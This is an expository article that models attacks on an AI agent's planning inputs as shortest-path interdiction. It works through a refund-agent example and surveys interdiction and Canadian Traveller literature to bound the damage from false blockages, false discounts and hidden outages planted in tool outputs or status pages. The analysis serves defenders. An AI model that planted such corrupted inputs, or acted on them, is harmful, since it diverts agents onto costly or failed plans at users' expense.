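# Shortest-path interdiction as a model of attacks on an AI agent's planning inputs

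## What is shortest-path interdiction, and how could it describe an attack on an AI planner?

Shortest-path interdiction is a problem from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. One party wants to cross a network by the shortest route, where length can stand for distance, time, money or another quantity. An adversary with limited means acts first, destroying some of the network's links or slowing them down. The problem is to find how much the adversary can lengthen the shortest remaining route. It has its roots in Cold War studies of enemy railways, but it applies to anything that can be drawn as a network of steps, each with a length.

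An AI agent's planning fits the shortest-path interdiction model, at least on paper. A delivery robot picks a route through a building. A customer-service agent built on a language model picks a sequence of database look-ups and payment requests. Both rely on information that an outsider may have tampered with, such as a map or an online service's reply. An attacker who makes a few steps in the shortest plan look unavailable can cause the agent to choose a longer one. If the model fits well, half a century of results on networks would let defenders calculate an upper limit on the damage and identify the few steps most worth guarding.

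### The two-move game

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. On a road map, the nodes are junctions and the edges are stretches of road. Each edge has a length, a number that can stand for kilometres, minutes or euros. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, and its length is the sum of the lengths of its edges. Computers can quickly find the shortest path between two nodes, even on a map of a whole continent. Nodes can also represent the positions of a Rubik's cube, with an edge for every turn of a face. The shortest path to the solved position is then the solution with the fewest turns.

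Interdiction adds an opponent. The attacker moves first and removes at most k edges, where k is the attacker's budget. The planner sees what is left and takes the shortest remaining path from the start s to the destination t. In symbols, the attacker can force a cost of

$$z^*(k)=\max_{S\subseteq E,\ |S|\le k}\ \ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(S)}\ \sum_{e\in P} c_e$$

Here E is the set of all edges, S is the set that the attacker removes, 𝒫(S) is the set of paths from s to t that avoid S, and c_e is the length of edge e. For any given S, the planner picks the shortest path in 𝒫(S). The attacker chooses the permitted S that makes this shortest path as long as possible. The resulting length, z*(k), is the interdiction optimum, and no choice of k edges can force a planner that minimises path length to take a longer path than this. To allow for edges that are harder to remove than others, *An Effective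 MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026) gives each edge a removal difficulty and limits the total difficulty of the removed edges. Setting every difficulty to one restores the limit on the number of edges.

An attacker may also slow an edge down without destroying it. Let d_e be the delay that an attack adds to edge e, and let x_e be 1 if the attacker hits that edge and 0 if not. The problem becomes

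$$\max_{x}\ \min_{P}\ \sum_{e\in P}\left(c_e+d_e x_e\right),\qquad x_e\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{e} x_e\le k$$

where P now ranges over all paths from s to t, because every path stays open and some merely cost more. The two versions are close relatives. Researchers often compute the removal version by giving each removed edge a large artificial delay, and Croella and colleagues worked out exactly how large it has to be. If the delay is too small, the planner still gains by using an edge that is supposed to be gone, and the calculation understates the damage. An excessive delay does no harm to the answer, but it makes the answer much slower to find.

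### The refund example

Suppose a customer-service agent has to refund an order. It starts at s without the customer's ID. Three tools can supply the ID and bring the agent to u: A1 costs 1, A2 costs 2 and A3 costs 3. From u, either of two payment tools, B1 or B2, issues the refund at a cost of 1 and completes the task at t. A manual route, L, runs straight from s to t and costs 10. The cost units could be minutes or cents.

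| Budget k | Most damaging removal | Cheapest remaining route | Cost, z*(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A1, then B1 | 2 |
| 1 | A1 | A2, then B1 | 3 |
| 2 | B1 and B2 | L | 10 |
| 3 | B1, B2 and L | none | no route |

The network has six edges, so there are fifteen possible pairs to remove when k = 2. Nine of the pairs leave the agent's cost at 2, four raise it to 3, and removing A1 and A2 raises it to 4. Only removing both B1 and B2 forces the agent onto L, at a cost of 10. Removing two edges at random would give an average cost of about 2.9, so nearly all the danger comes from that one pair, which does not include A1, the best single target. The cost inflation factor is the agent's cost under attack divided by its cost without one, and it is 1.5 for k = 1 and 5 for k = 2.

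Delaying edges has slightly different effects from removing them. If the attacker can only delay B1 and B2, by d each, the agent's shortest route has length 2 + d while d is below 8. At 8, the route through L is just as short, so a longer delay gains the attacker nothing, and delaying the two edges by 8 is as effective as removing them. If the attacker can target three edges, removing B1, B2 and L leaves no route, whereas delaying each of them by 20 leaves a route of length 22.

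A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates s from t, and the smallest cut in the refund example has three edges. An attacker whose budget k is at least that large can block every path, which makes the agent's task impossible and leaves no finite shortest-path length to measure. Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018) therefore assume in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges* that k is smaller than any cut. Interdiction theory usually covers attacks that lengthen the agent's shortest path but still let it finish the task.

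### From Soviet railways to the most vital arcs

In 1955 T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They modeled the system as a network of 105 links and found a bottleneck with a capacity of 163,000 tons. Textbooks cite the report as the origin of the maximum-flow problem, which is to find how much a network can carry. Schrijver, who had the Pentagon declassify the report in 1999, points out in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* (2002) that Harris and Ross were trying to solve the reverse problem of how to cut the network with the least effort.

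Later military work kept tonnage as the measure. McMasters and Mustin (1970), in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, asked which supply links to hit, and how hard, on a limited budget. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, studied a similar choice for a field commander who faces an enemy on several battlefields and wants to limit the flow of war material.

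Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, made the length of the route the target. Their attacker buys extra length on any edge at a fixed price per unit to make the shortest path as long as the budget allows. Golden (1978), in *A problem in network interdiction*, instead looked for the cheapest way to increase the shortest path to a given length. Both versions reduce to a minimum-cost flow problem, the task of shipping goods through a network as cheaply as possible, which computers solve efficiently.

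That convenience depends on the attacker being able to add length in small amounts, but a bridge is either destroyed or left intact. Sha and Corley studied the all-or-nothing problem in *Most vital links and nodes in weighted networks* (1982). Malik, Mittal and Gupta gave it a lasting name in *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* (1989), where an "arc" is a one-way edge. They found the single most vital arc about as quickly as one finds a shortest path. *Finding the most vital arcs in a network* (Ball, Golden and Vohra, 1989) studied arcs with different removal costs. Most later work builds on the general treatment in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002), which handled destruction and delay in one framework and introduced methods that ran orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem with a standard solver.

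Those methods had to be clever because the problem is NP-hard, as Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber proved in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes* (1995), even for networks whose edges all have length one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for many other problems, including the travelling-salesman problem, for which nobody has found one. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows like a fixed power of the input size rather than exponentially. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a network with six edges is still easy to solve. With a thousand edges and k = 10, however, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to compare. An attacker who cannot find the optimum may settle for a solution near it, and the approximation factor measures how near. Bazgan and colleagues define this factor as the ratio between the value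 found and the best possible value, with the larger number on top, so that 1 is perfect. In the refund example, an attacker who removes A1 and A2 gets 4 when the best possible value is 10, a factor of 2.5. An algorithm has an approximation factor of 2 only if its result is within a factor of 2 of the optimum on every network.

### Reading an agent as a network

*GABench* (2026), a benchmark of graph-analysis tasks, uses "agent" to mean an autonomous system that uses a large language model to reason, plan, call tools and interact with an environment until it has done what a user asked. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as a search engine or a payment service, and the tool output is the text or data it returns. The planner is the component that chooses the sequence of actions. In a robot it is often an algorithm that finds routes on a map, and in a language-model agent it is usually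 the language model itself. The planner also needs a world model, which is its expectation of what each action will lead to and how much time, money or other resources it will take. The attacks considered here target the agent's planning inputs, which are the map, the world model and the tool outputs.

| In the network | For an agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Node | a situation the agent can be in | "has the customer's ID" (u) |
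| Edge | an action or tool call | looking up the ID with A1 |
| Length | time, money or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) | 1 for A1, 10 for L |
| Path | a complete plan | A1, then B1 |
| Removed edge | an action reported as unavailable | "B1 is out of service" |
| Added delay | an action made slower or dearer, or reported to be so | "B1 has a long queue" |
| Budget k | the number of edges or reported values the attacker may change | 2 |

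Some designers already build agents this way, so the correspondence is more than an analogy. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) describe each tool by the facts it needs and the facts it produces. The agent's situation is the set of facts it has so far, a tool call moves it to a larger set, and a plan is a path from what it knows to what the task requires. Their software runs an ordinary shortest-path search to decide which tool to show the language model next. When asked to move a dentist appointment, the system works out that it must search the calendar first, since only that search yields the identifier the update tool needs. The refund example has the same structure, but with several routes instead of one.

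Each edge can also have a weight for the resources its action uses. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026), which concerns agents that answer database queries, gives every action a non-negative weight for the delay, computation or money it requires, and calls to the language model have by far the largest weights. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) describes a planner for web agents that drafts several plans in parallel, discards the invalid ones, estimates the total weight of each remaining plan and runs the one with the lowest estimate. The planner compares only the plans it drafted, so it can miss one with a lower weight.

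Tests of agents also include a counterpart to removing an edge. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 300 cases in which an error replaces the output of a tool the task depends on, and the agent is offered a substitute. In interdiction terms, the attacker has a budget of one and removes an edge that has a detour.

### What the model assumes

Applying the formula to an agent means assuming, among other things, that the graph is finite and known in full. The attacker needs the whole graph to find the worst S, and the planner needs to know what is left of it to find the best path. A road network comes close to meeting this assumption. *GABench*, by contrast, treats an agent's task as partially observable, meaning that the agent has to infer the underlying situation from its observations. An agent with a web browser can also take actions that nobody listed in advance.

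Edge weights must also be fixed and additive, so that each edge adds the same amount to every path that uses it. Language-model agents fit this assumption poorly because the model commonly rereads the earlier conversation at each step, so the same tool call uses more tokens late in a run than early. Separate nodes for "has the ID after a short search" and "has the ID after a long search" can fix this, but they make the graph grow quickly.

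The planner must minimise cost, and *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well language models do that. It gave ten models travel-planning tasks in which every tool had a stated price and the goal was to finish as cheaply as possible. On five-step tasks, GPT-5, the best of the ten, produced the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 13.7% of the time. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 fell to 74.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 35.2%. Later models probably score higher.

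The formula is less reliable when an agent plans imperfectly. Suppose a refund agent always picks the highest-cost look-up tool that works. Before any attack, its plan has a cost of 4 instead of 2. If an attacker removes A1, the cost is still 4, which is above the supposed ceiling of 3. If the attacker removes B1 and B2, the cost rises to 10, as it would for any other agent, so the cost inflation factor is 2.5 instead of 5. A careless agent can therefore look robust only because its plan was wasteful before the attack. Some agents also choose a higher-cost plan on purpose because it gives a better answer, and the formula doesn't account for that trade-off.

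Qian and colleagues then disrupted the tasks midway, banning tools in some runs and changing prices in others, which amounts to removing and lengthening edges. Bans altered the cheapest route more, but price changes did more harm to the models' plans. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 matched the cheapest sequence only 34.9% of the time. The formula assumes that the planner knows about the damage at once, but the agents received a notice of each ban and none of the price changes. Qian and colleagues suspect that this explains why price changes did more harm, since an agent has to notice a change before it can plan around it.

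Finally, the budget has to be something one can count. An air force can count bridges, but a corrupted tool output may carry several false values, and it is not obvious whether that is one change or many. If B1 and B2 both publish their status on the same web page, one false sentence on that page can remove both from the agent's plan. That single edit raises the agent's cost to 10, whereas the table gives 3 for k = 1.

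## Does it matter whether the attacker changes the world or only what the agent believes?

In classical interdiction the damage is real and the planner can see it. If a bridge is down, the railway's staff know and reroute the train. An attacker who corrupts an agent's planning inputs usually changes only the descriptions the agent plans from, not the tools themselves. Every plan then has a believed cost, calculated from the agent's inputs, and a realised cost, which the agent incurs when it carries out the plan. The two are always equal in classical interdiction, so it needs only one figure.

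Each edge e has a true cost c_e and a cost ĉ_e given by the agent's inputs. A path P has a realised cost c(P), the sum of c_e over its edges, and a believed cost ĉ(P), the sum of ĉ_e over its edges. The agent takes the path P̂ with the lowest believed cost, and the attacker wants c(P̂) to be as large as possible.

The table shows the effects of five attacks on the refund example, where an undisturbed agent takes a path of length 2. The last column gives z\*(k), the greatest path length an attacker could force by openly removing the same number of edges.

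| Attack | Edges affected | Believed cost | Realised cost | z\*(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 work, but the agent reads that they are down | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B1 and B2 cost 1 each, but the agent reads 6 each | 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| B1 and B2 really cost 6 each, and the agent knows | 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| L costs 10, but the agent reads 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| B1 and B2 are down, but the agent reads that they work | 2 | 2 at the start | 12 | 10 |

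In the first four rows, the agent only has to plan once and follow its plan. In the last row, it has to replan when it discovers the truth, and that case needs a separate theory.

### Reports that make actions look worse

A false blockage is a corrupted input that marks a usable action as unavailable. If a status page wrongly lists B1 and B2 as down, the agent uses L at a cost of 10, as it would if both tools had failed. The same holds on every network because the agent's plan avoids all the edges it believes are blocked. The plan therefore contains only edges whose reported costs are true, and it is the plan the agent would have chosen had the blockages been real. The highest cost an attacker can force with k false blockages is therefore z\*(k).

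Whether a failure is real or only apparent affects the agent's regret, which is the realised cost minus the cost of the best plan actually available. If B1 and B2 have really failed, L is the best plan and the regret is zero. If they only appear to have failed, a plan with a cost of 2 is still available, so the regret is 8. If B1, B2 and L all falsely appear blocked, the agent abandons a refund that it could have issued at a cost of 2.

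An attacker may also exaggerate a cost without calling the action unavailable. Suppose that the attacker changes at most k reported costs, all of them upwards, and let Q be the cheapest path that avoids the changed edges. Then

$$c(\hat P)\ \le\ \hat c(\hat P)\ \le\ \hat c(Q)\ =\ c(Q)\ \le\ z^*(k).$$

Suppose an attacker can only exaggerate the costs of up to k edges. Let P̂ be the path the agent chooses, and let Q be the shortest path that would remain if those edges were actually removed. No report is too low, so P̂'s real cost is at most its believed cost. The agent preferred P̂ to Q, so P̂'s believed cost is at most Q's. Q avoids the altered edges, so its believed cost is its real cost. That cost is at most z\*(k), the highest shortest-path cost that removing k edges can force, so P̂'s real cost is at most z\*(k) too. False blockages reach this limit, so the attacker can do no better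 than report the right edges as blocked.

Milder exaggerations often achieve nothing. If the attacker adds 5 to the reported costs of B1 and B2, the agent expects a cost of 7, which is still below L's 10, so it keeps its plan and its actual cost is 2. A real increase of 5 on both would have raised that cost to 7. Even a small real delay raises the agent's cost, whereas a reported delay has no effect below 8 and, above 8, sends the agent to L at a cost of 10. So an attacker who wants to divert an agent needs to know roughly how much more the next-best plan costs.

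### Reports that make actions look better

The bound fails as soon as one reported cost is too low. A false discount is a corrupted input that understates an action's cost. If the agent reads that L costs 1, it prefers L to the route through A1 and B1 and incurs L's true cost of 10. This one changed value therefore does more damage than the bound allows, since z\*(1) is 3. The gap has no upper limit. If L really cost 1,000, the same false discount would make the agent incur a cost of 1,000, while z\*(1) would still be 3 because no single removal forces the agent off the low-cost routes.

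Interdiction makes good routes worse, so the agent always ends up on the best of what is left. A discount makes a bad route look good, and the agent may end up on the worst route in the network. With false discounts, then, the costs of the dearest plans matter, and the interdiction optimum contains no information about those. (An attacker who can also make up actions that do not exist escapes even this ceiling.)

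Discounts are limited when reported costs cannot go below zero. Discounting a single edge can attract the agent only if the rest of some path through that edge costs less than the agent's current plan. L runs straight from s to t, so no other edge adds to its cost. A3 must be followed by B1 or B2, which adds a cost of 1. That is less than the current plan's cost of 2, so reporting A3's cost as zero draws the agent onto a route with a realised cost of 4. On a route of ten expensive steps, reducing one step's reported cost to zero would rarely be enough to attract the agent, and the attacker would have to discount most of the steps.

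A different bound survives when the false figures stay within some range of the truth. Suppose that the inputs understate no cost by more than a factor a and overstate none by more than a factor b, so that c_e/a ≤ ĉ_e ≤ b·c_e on every edge. Let P\* be the path that is truly cheapest. Then

$$c(\hat P)\ \le\ a\,\hat c(\hat P)\ \le\ a\,\hat c(P^*)\ \le\ ab\,c(P^*).$$

The outer steps apply the two limits edge by edge, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred P̂. The true length of P̂ is therefore at most ab times that of the truly shortest path, even if the attacker alters every figure in the network.

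In the refund example, reporting L's cost as 1 understates it by a factor of 10, so the bound is 10 × 2 = 20, while the realised cost is 10. The bound can also be exact. If L's cost is reported as 2, an understatement by a factor of 5, L ties with the best route, and the bound of 5 × 2 = 10 equals the realised cost if the agent chooses L. If no report is off by more than a factor of 2 in either direction, the bound is 8, so the agent can never take L, which has a true cost of 10. The attacker can still raise the realised cost to 4 by doubling the reported cost of A1 and halving that of A3.

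The two bounds are useful against different attackers. An attacker who can report a few actions as unavailable overstates their costs without limit, so b is infinite and only z\*(k) is useful. If the attacker can instead misreport every cost by up to 20% in either direction, k covers the whole network and z\*(k) is useless. The other bound still limits the agent's cost to 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the optimum, because a report that is 20% too low understates the true cost by a factor of 1.25.

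### Blockages that the agent finds on the way

An attacker can also do real damage and hide it. If B1 and B2 have failed but the agent's inputs list both as working, the agent takes A1 for 1, finds at u that neither payment tool responds, goes back for another 1, and takes L for 10. The total is 12, two more than if it had known from the start. If each failed call to a payment tool also adds 1, the total is 14.

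Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991), in *Shortest paths without a map*, gave this kind of trip its standard form, the Canadian Traveller's Problem. A traveller has a complete road map, but snow may have closed some roads, and the traveller discovers a closure only on reaching one end of the road. They treated the weather as a malicious opponent who closes roads to maximise the ratio between the distance travelled and the shortest open route. Working out a strategy that guarantees a given ratio is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input size. Those problems include every problem in NP and probably harder ones.

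Westphal proved in 2008 that when at most k roads are closed, no strategy without random choices can guarantee a ratio, known as the competitive ratio, below 2k + 1. *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris, 2022) describes a simple strategy that achieves this bound. The traveller sets out on the shortest route, returns to the start on meeting a closure, and sets out again on the shortest route that avoids the closures found so far. Each route is the shortest in a network with only some of the closed roads removed, so none is longer than the shortest route that is really open. The traveller makes at most k failed round trips, each at most twice that length, and one successful trip, so the total is at most 2k + 1 times that length.

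No fixed strategy does better in the worst case. Suppose there are k + 1 separate routes of equal length, and the opponent can close k of them just short of the destination. The opponent can predict the order in which the traveller will try the routes, and leaves only the last one open. With three routes of length 10 and two closures, the traveller covers 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 instead of 10.

Interdiction theory therefore still limits how much hidden blockages can lengthen the agent's route, though less tightly. When k edges are blocked, a fully informed agent's route has length at most z\*(k), so the route of an agent that follows Westphal's strategy has length at most (2k + 1) z\*(k). In the refund example, that limit is 50, and the agent's route has length 12. The gap is wide because the agent finds both blocked edges at once, after a first leg of length 1.

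The guarantee rests on several assumptions. Demaine, Huang and colleagues list two in *Canadians Should Travel Randomly*: a closed road stays closed, and some route to the destination always remains. The traveller must also know all the lengths in advance and be able to return along any road over the same distance. A robot in a corridor roughly meets that last condition. A software agent often needs no extra steps to go back, since a customer's ID stays known once a tool has supplied it, but sometimes it can't go back at all, as when it has sent a payment. Outages also end, whereas the guarantee assumes that closed roads stay closed. Bar-Noy and Schieber studied a version in *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (1991) in which blocked roads reopen after a recovery time, which is closer to a tool that refuses requests for a minute and then works again.

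Many agents replan from wherever they are instead of returning to the start. This has a much worse guarantee, because on general networks the ratio can grow exponentially in k. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, show how replanning goes wrong even on a plain square grid. Their traveller starts three steps from the destination. After one step, it finds the way ahead and the way down closed, so it goes up one row to the next crossing, which is closed too. This repeats row after row, and each time the traveller correctly chooses the shortest route given what it knows. With ten closures it walks 21 steps, although a five-step detour was open the whole time.

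They give the traveller a distance allowance that doubles each round, so that it does not persist in one direction for too long. On grids without holes, where every step has the same length, the ratio grows only like the square root of k, and no deterministic strategy can improve on that rate. If the steps have arbitrary lengths, or the grid has large holes, the worst case again grows in proportion to k. The result might therefore help a robot on an open warehouse floor, but it does little for an agent whose tools differ in price by a factor of ten or more.

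Random choices help somewhat, because the opponent can no longer tell which route the traveller will try last. Demaine and colleagues proved that a randomised strategy can achieve an expected ratio of about 1.71k + 1 against an opponent who must choose the k closures beforehand. For two closures, that is about 4.4, compared with 5 without random choices. No randomised strategy can get below k + 1.

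Finally, an attacker may wait until the agent is under way. *Monte Carlo tree search for dynamic shortest-path interdiction* (Bochkarev and Smith, 2024) studies a game in which the interdictor has one overall budget and can add delays before each step of the evader (the usual term in this literature for the side that wants the short route). Suppose that the interdictor can add a delay of 20 to any two edges of the refund example. A naive agent goes to u, the interdictor then delays B1 and B2, and the agent turns back, for a total length of 12. An agent that foresees this takes L at once, for a total length of 10, and the interdictor does not have to add any delay.

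### How far to trust a report of a blockage

The Canadian traveller starts with a map on which every road may be open. An agent more often has a report that particular roads are closed, which may be wrong. Bampis and colleagues added such reports to the problem and asked what it costs to believe them. Let the agent insist on paying less than 1 + ε times the optimum whenever the reports are correct. They proved that its ratio when the reports are wrong is then at least

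$$2k-1+\frac{4k}{\varepsilon},$$

and they gave a strategy that achieves this. A small ε means a trusting agent. At ε = 2k the formula gives 2k + 1, the same as for a traveller who has no reports at all.

Two false reports are enough to produce the worst case. Suppose k = 2 and ε = 0.5, and there are two routes of length 1 that are reported closed and one of length 8 that is reported open. If the agent tries both short routes first and the reports turn out to be right, it travels 2 + 2 + 8 = 12, which is 1.5 times the optimum and just too much. It must therefore try the long route before at least one of the short ones. The attacker closes the long route at its far end, along with any short route the agent tries before it, and leaves the other short route open. The agent then travels 2 + 16 + 1 = 19, although a route of length 1 was open. Together, the false blockage and the hidden real one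 do more harm than either would alone.

Under this strategy, the agent tries the routes reported as closed, in order of length, as long as the round trips add up to less than ε times the length of the best route listed as open. In the refund example, with B1 and B2 reported as down, a round trip by the short route has length at most 4, and L has length 10. An agent with ε = 0.5 accepts less than 5 in wasted travel, so it goes to u to check. It travels 2 instead of 10 if the report is false, and 12 instead of 10 if the report is true. An agent with ε = 0.4 or less takes L without checking.

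Looking helps here because a wasted trip to u is short compared with L. Looking would not catch a falsely low value for L, because the agent's map then reports nothing as closed, and the agent learns the true length only by traveling that route.

### Interdictors who know more than the evader

Operations researchers have studied unequal information for some time, mostly with smugglers as the evaders and governments as the interdictors. In Bailey and Bayrak (2008), in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information*, the two sides hold different information about the network, and the interdictor does better than in the standard problem. The structure is easiest to see in the notation that Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, use for a similar game. With the delays d_e and the choices x_e of the classical problem, the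 interdictor solves

$$\max_{x}\sum_{e\in\hat P(x)}\left(c_e+d_e x_e\right),\qquad \hat P(x)\in\arg\min_{P}\sum_{e\in P}\left(\hat c_e+d_e x_e\right),$$

with at most k edges hit. The evader chooses by its estimates ĉ, and the interdictor counts the true costs c. If the estimates are right, this is the classical problem with delays.

In this game the delays are real and visible, and the evader's errors predate the attack. Under any given attack, a misinformed evader's path is at least as long as a well-informed evader's. This reverses the earlier bound, so the classical optimum is now the least that the interdictor can obtain. Suppose that the refund agent has an old price list on which L costs 2.5. Without an attack the error is harmless, since the agent takes the cheap route and pays 2. If A1 really fails and the agent knows it, the best remaining look-up leads to a total of 3. The agent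 chooses L instead, expecting it to cost 2.5, and pays 10, which is more than three times z\*(1).

In other models the interdictor deliberately creates the errors. Salmerón (2011), in *Deception Tactics for Network Interdiction*, gives a security planner three kinds of asset to place on roads: visible checkpoints, traps that only the planner knows about, and decoys such as unmonitored surveillance cameras. The evader picks the route that appears to offer the best chance of getting through, while the planner evaluates that route by its true chance. Chances multiply along a route, so taking logarithms turns the evader's choice into a shortest-path problem. A visible checkpoint is classical interdiction, a trap is hidden damage, and a decoy is an exaggerated report. None of the three makes a road look safer than an ordinary one, which would be a false discount. Baycik and Sullivan (2019), in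 *Robust location of hidden interdictions on a shortest path network*, place traps so that they still work if their positions partly leak out.

Salmerón also considers evaders who suspect deception. One kind computes its best route, rules out one random edge on it and plans again. This protects the refund agent from the false discount on L, because L is the only edge on its route, so the agent rules it out and pays 2. When nobody is attacking, the agent rules out A1 half the time and pays 3. The other half, it rules out B1 and still pays 2 by way of B2. It therefore pays 2.5 on average, a quarter more than necessary.

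The interdictor may be the one who is wrong. *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (Punla-Green, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes an interdictor who buys sensors and doubts the manufacturer's figures, while the evader plans around the sensors as advertised. If the advertised delay on B1 and B2 is 5 and the true delay is 2, the agent expects a path length of 7 but the actual length is 4. If the advertised delay is 9, the agent goes to L, with a path length of 10, even when the sensors are broken. The detour is equally long whether or not the delay is real, so an interdictor who doubts its equipment should prefer attacks that make the evader avoid the edge altogether.

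Bochkarev and Smith observe that most of these models give the interdictor the better information because the interdictor owns the network. That assumption suits a dishonest tool provider, who knows what its own service really costs. It fits less well when the attacker is an outsider who has inserted a false sentence into a web page and can only guess at the agent's alternatives.

### When the planner predicts the costs itself

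Hartmann and Naghizadeh study an evader that doesn't know the edge costs and predicts them with a model trained on past examples. The evader doesn't learn during the game. It predicts the costs of a new network, observes which edges the interdictor has raised the cost of and by how much, and then takes the path that looks shortest. The interdictor knows both the true costs and the evader's predictions.

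There are two common ways to train such a predictor. Prediction-focused learning penalises the squared error of each predicted cost. Decision-focused learning penalises only the regret of the path chosen from the predictions, on the reasoning that errors do no harm if they don't change the decision. Without an opponent, decision-focused learning often works better, since a simple model can use its limited capacity for the distinctions that affect which path is chosen.

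An interdictor can make differences between routes matter that didn't affect the agent's choice before. With the old price list, an estimate of 2.5 for L has zero regret in training because the agent takes the cheap route anyway, so decision-focused training does not correct it. Prediction-focused training would penalise the error of 7.5 and push the estimate towards 10. Hartmann and Naghizadeh demonstrate the same problem with two routes and a delay of 3. The evader needs to know only which route is shorter before the attack, but afterwards it needs to know whether the difference is more or less than 3, which decision-focused training did not teach it.

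Their remedy is to train on networks that contain interdictions, either random ones or the worst ones under the true costs. They tested the four training methods on a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges and 70 possible routes, and on the road network of Anaheim, California, with 914 edges. The interdictor could hit five edges. The costs were synthetic, generated by a polynomial of five features with up to 50% noise, and higher-degree polynomials made them harder to predict. They trained each predictor on 500 examples and repeated every experiment five times. They measured regret as a percentage of the cost a fully informed evader would incur under the same attack.

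On the grid with the easier costs, the methods had similar average regret. With the harder costs, decision-focused training beat prediction-focused training when there was no interdiction. Under interdiction, its regret was about 13 percentage points higher, or 26% in relative terms, which implies a regret of roughly 50% for the prediction-focused evader. Training on random interdictions lowered the regret to about 3 points below the prediction-focused figure, and training on worst-case interdictions lowered it to about 6 points below.

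The Anaheim results are less consistent. With the easier of the two cost functions, prediction-focused training did better under interdiction than all three alternatives, including the two that Hartmann and Naghizadeh designed for interdiction. Its worst run was more than 5 points better than the best run of any other method. With the harder function, prediction-focused training did worst. Average regret under attack was 100 points lower with ordinary decision-focused training, 110 points lower with random interdictions and 150 points lower with worst-case ones. The reported differences are consistent with regrets of about 180%, 80%, 70% and 30%, which would make the worst-trained evader's path cost nearly three times that of an informed evader.

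The evidence for the weakness is therefore stronger than the evidence for any fix. Errors that are harmless in ordinary use can become harmful once an attacker closes roads, and a test without an attacker does not reveal them. The best training method depended on the network and on how hard the costs were to predict, and five runs with synthetic costs are not enough to establish which method is best. The percentages compare a misinformed evader with an informed one on the same damaged network. They leave out the cost that the damage adds for both, so they are not cost inflation factors.

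The interdictor in these experiments never changes the features the evader uses to make predictions. An interdictor who could change them would choose ĉ as well as x, and might not need to do any real damage, since a single false discount on L is enough to make the refund agent incur a cost of 10.

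## Why is the most damaging set of changes hard to find?

In the refund example, A1 is the best single edge to remove, but the best pair is B1 and B2. An attacker therefore can't rely on finding the best large attack by adding to the best small one. Proofs since 1989 have shown that no efficient method can find the most damaging set of changes on every network, or even a set that does nearly as much damage, unless many other problems thought to be hard also have efficient solutions.

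### Edges that matter only in combination

Greedy choice, which repeatedly removes the edge that does the most damage at that point, can fall short of the best attack by any amount. With a budget of two, a greedy attacker removes A1 and then A2, leaving the agent with a shortest path of length 4, while removing B1 and B2 would raise it to 10. The shortfall has no limit because the length of L determines the best result but doesn't affect the greedy attack. If L had length 1,000, removing B1 and B2 would leave a shortest path of length 1,000, and the greedy result would still be 4.

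Greedy choice does well on problems with diminishing returns, where each item adds less as more are chosen. In interdiction, returns can increase. Removing either B1 or B2 alone adds nothing to the agent's cost, but removing both adds 8. An attacker who blocked one tool at a time and measured the agent's cost would conclude that the payment tools were not worth attacking. A defender who ranked the tools the same way would leave them unguarded.

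Swapping edges one at a time doesn't fix the problem. Once the attacker has removed A1 and A2, exchanging either edge for any other lowers the agent's cost from 4 to 3 or 2, so an attacker who accepts only improvements is stuck at 4. Choosing two edges at a time can also fail. If the graph also has a third payment tool, B3, and a fourth look-up, A4, that costs 4, an attacker with a budget of three who first picks the best pair and then the best addition removes A1, A2 and A3. This raises the agent's cost to 5, whereas removing the three payment tools would have raised it to 10.

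### Blocking a task and making it expensive

Stopping the refund altogether requires a cut, and finding the smallest cut is much easier than finding the most damaging set of changes. By a theorem Menger published in 1927, the number of edges in the smallest cut equals the largest number of routes from s to t that have no edge in common. The refund example has three such routes (A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and L), so its smallest cut has three edges. Standard maximum-flow methods find both the routes and the cut in polynomial time, which computer scientists generally consider fast. The routes also prove that no smaller attack would work.

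*Length-Bounded Cuts and Flows*, by Baier, Erlebach and colleagues, shows that Menger's theorem can fail when the attacker only wants every route to be longer than some limit. Its smallest example network has a main road of three edges, each with two alternative detours of two edges. Suppose the attacker wants to eliminate every route of four edges or fewer. Such a route can take at most one detour, so it uses at least two of the three main edges, and any two such routes share an edge. If Menger's theorem held here, one removal would be enough. But removing one main edge still leaves a route of exactly four edges, so the attacker needs two removals. The gap grows with the network. With 201 main edges, 101 detours beside each and a limit of 301 edges, any two routes within the limit still share an edge, but the attacker has to remove 101 edges.

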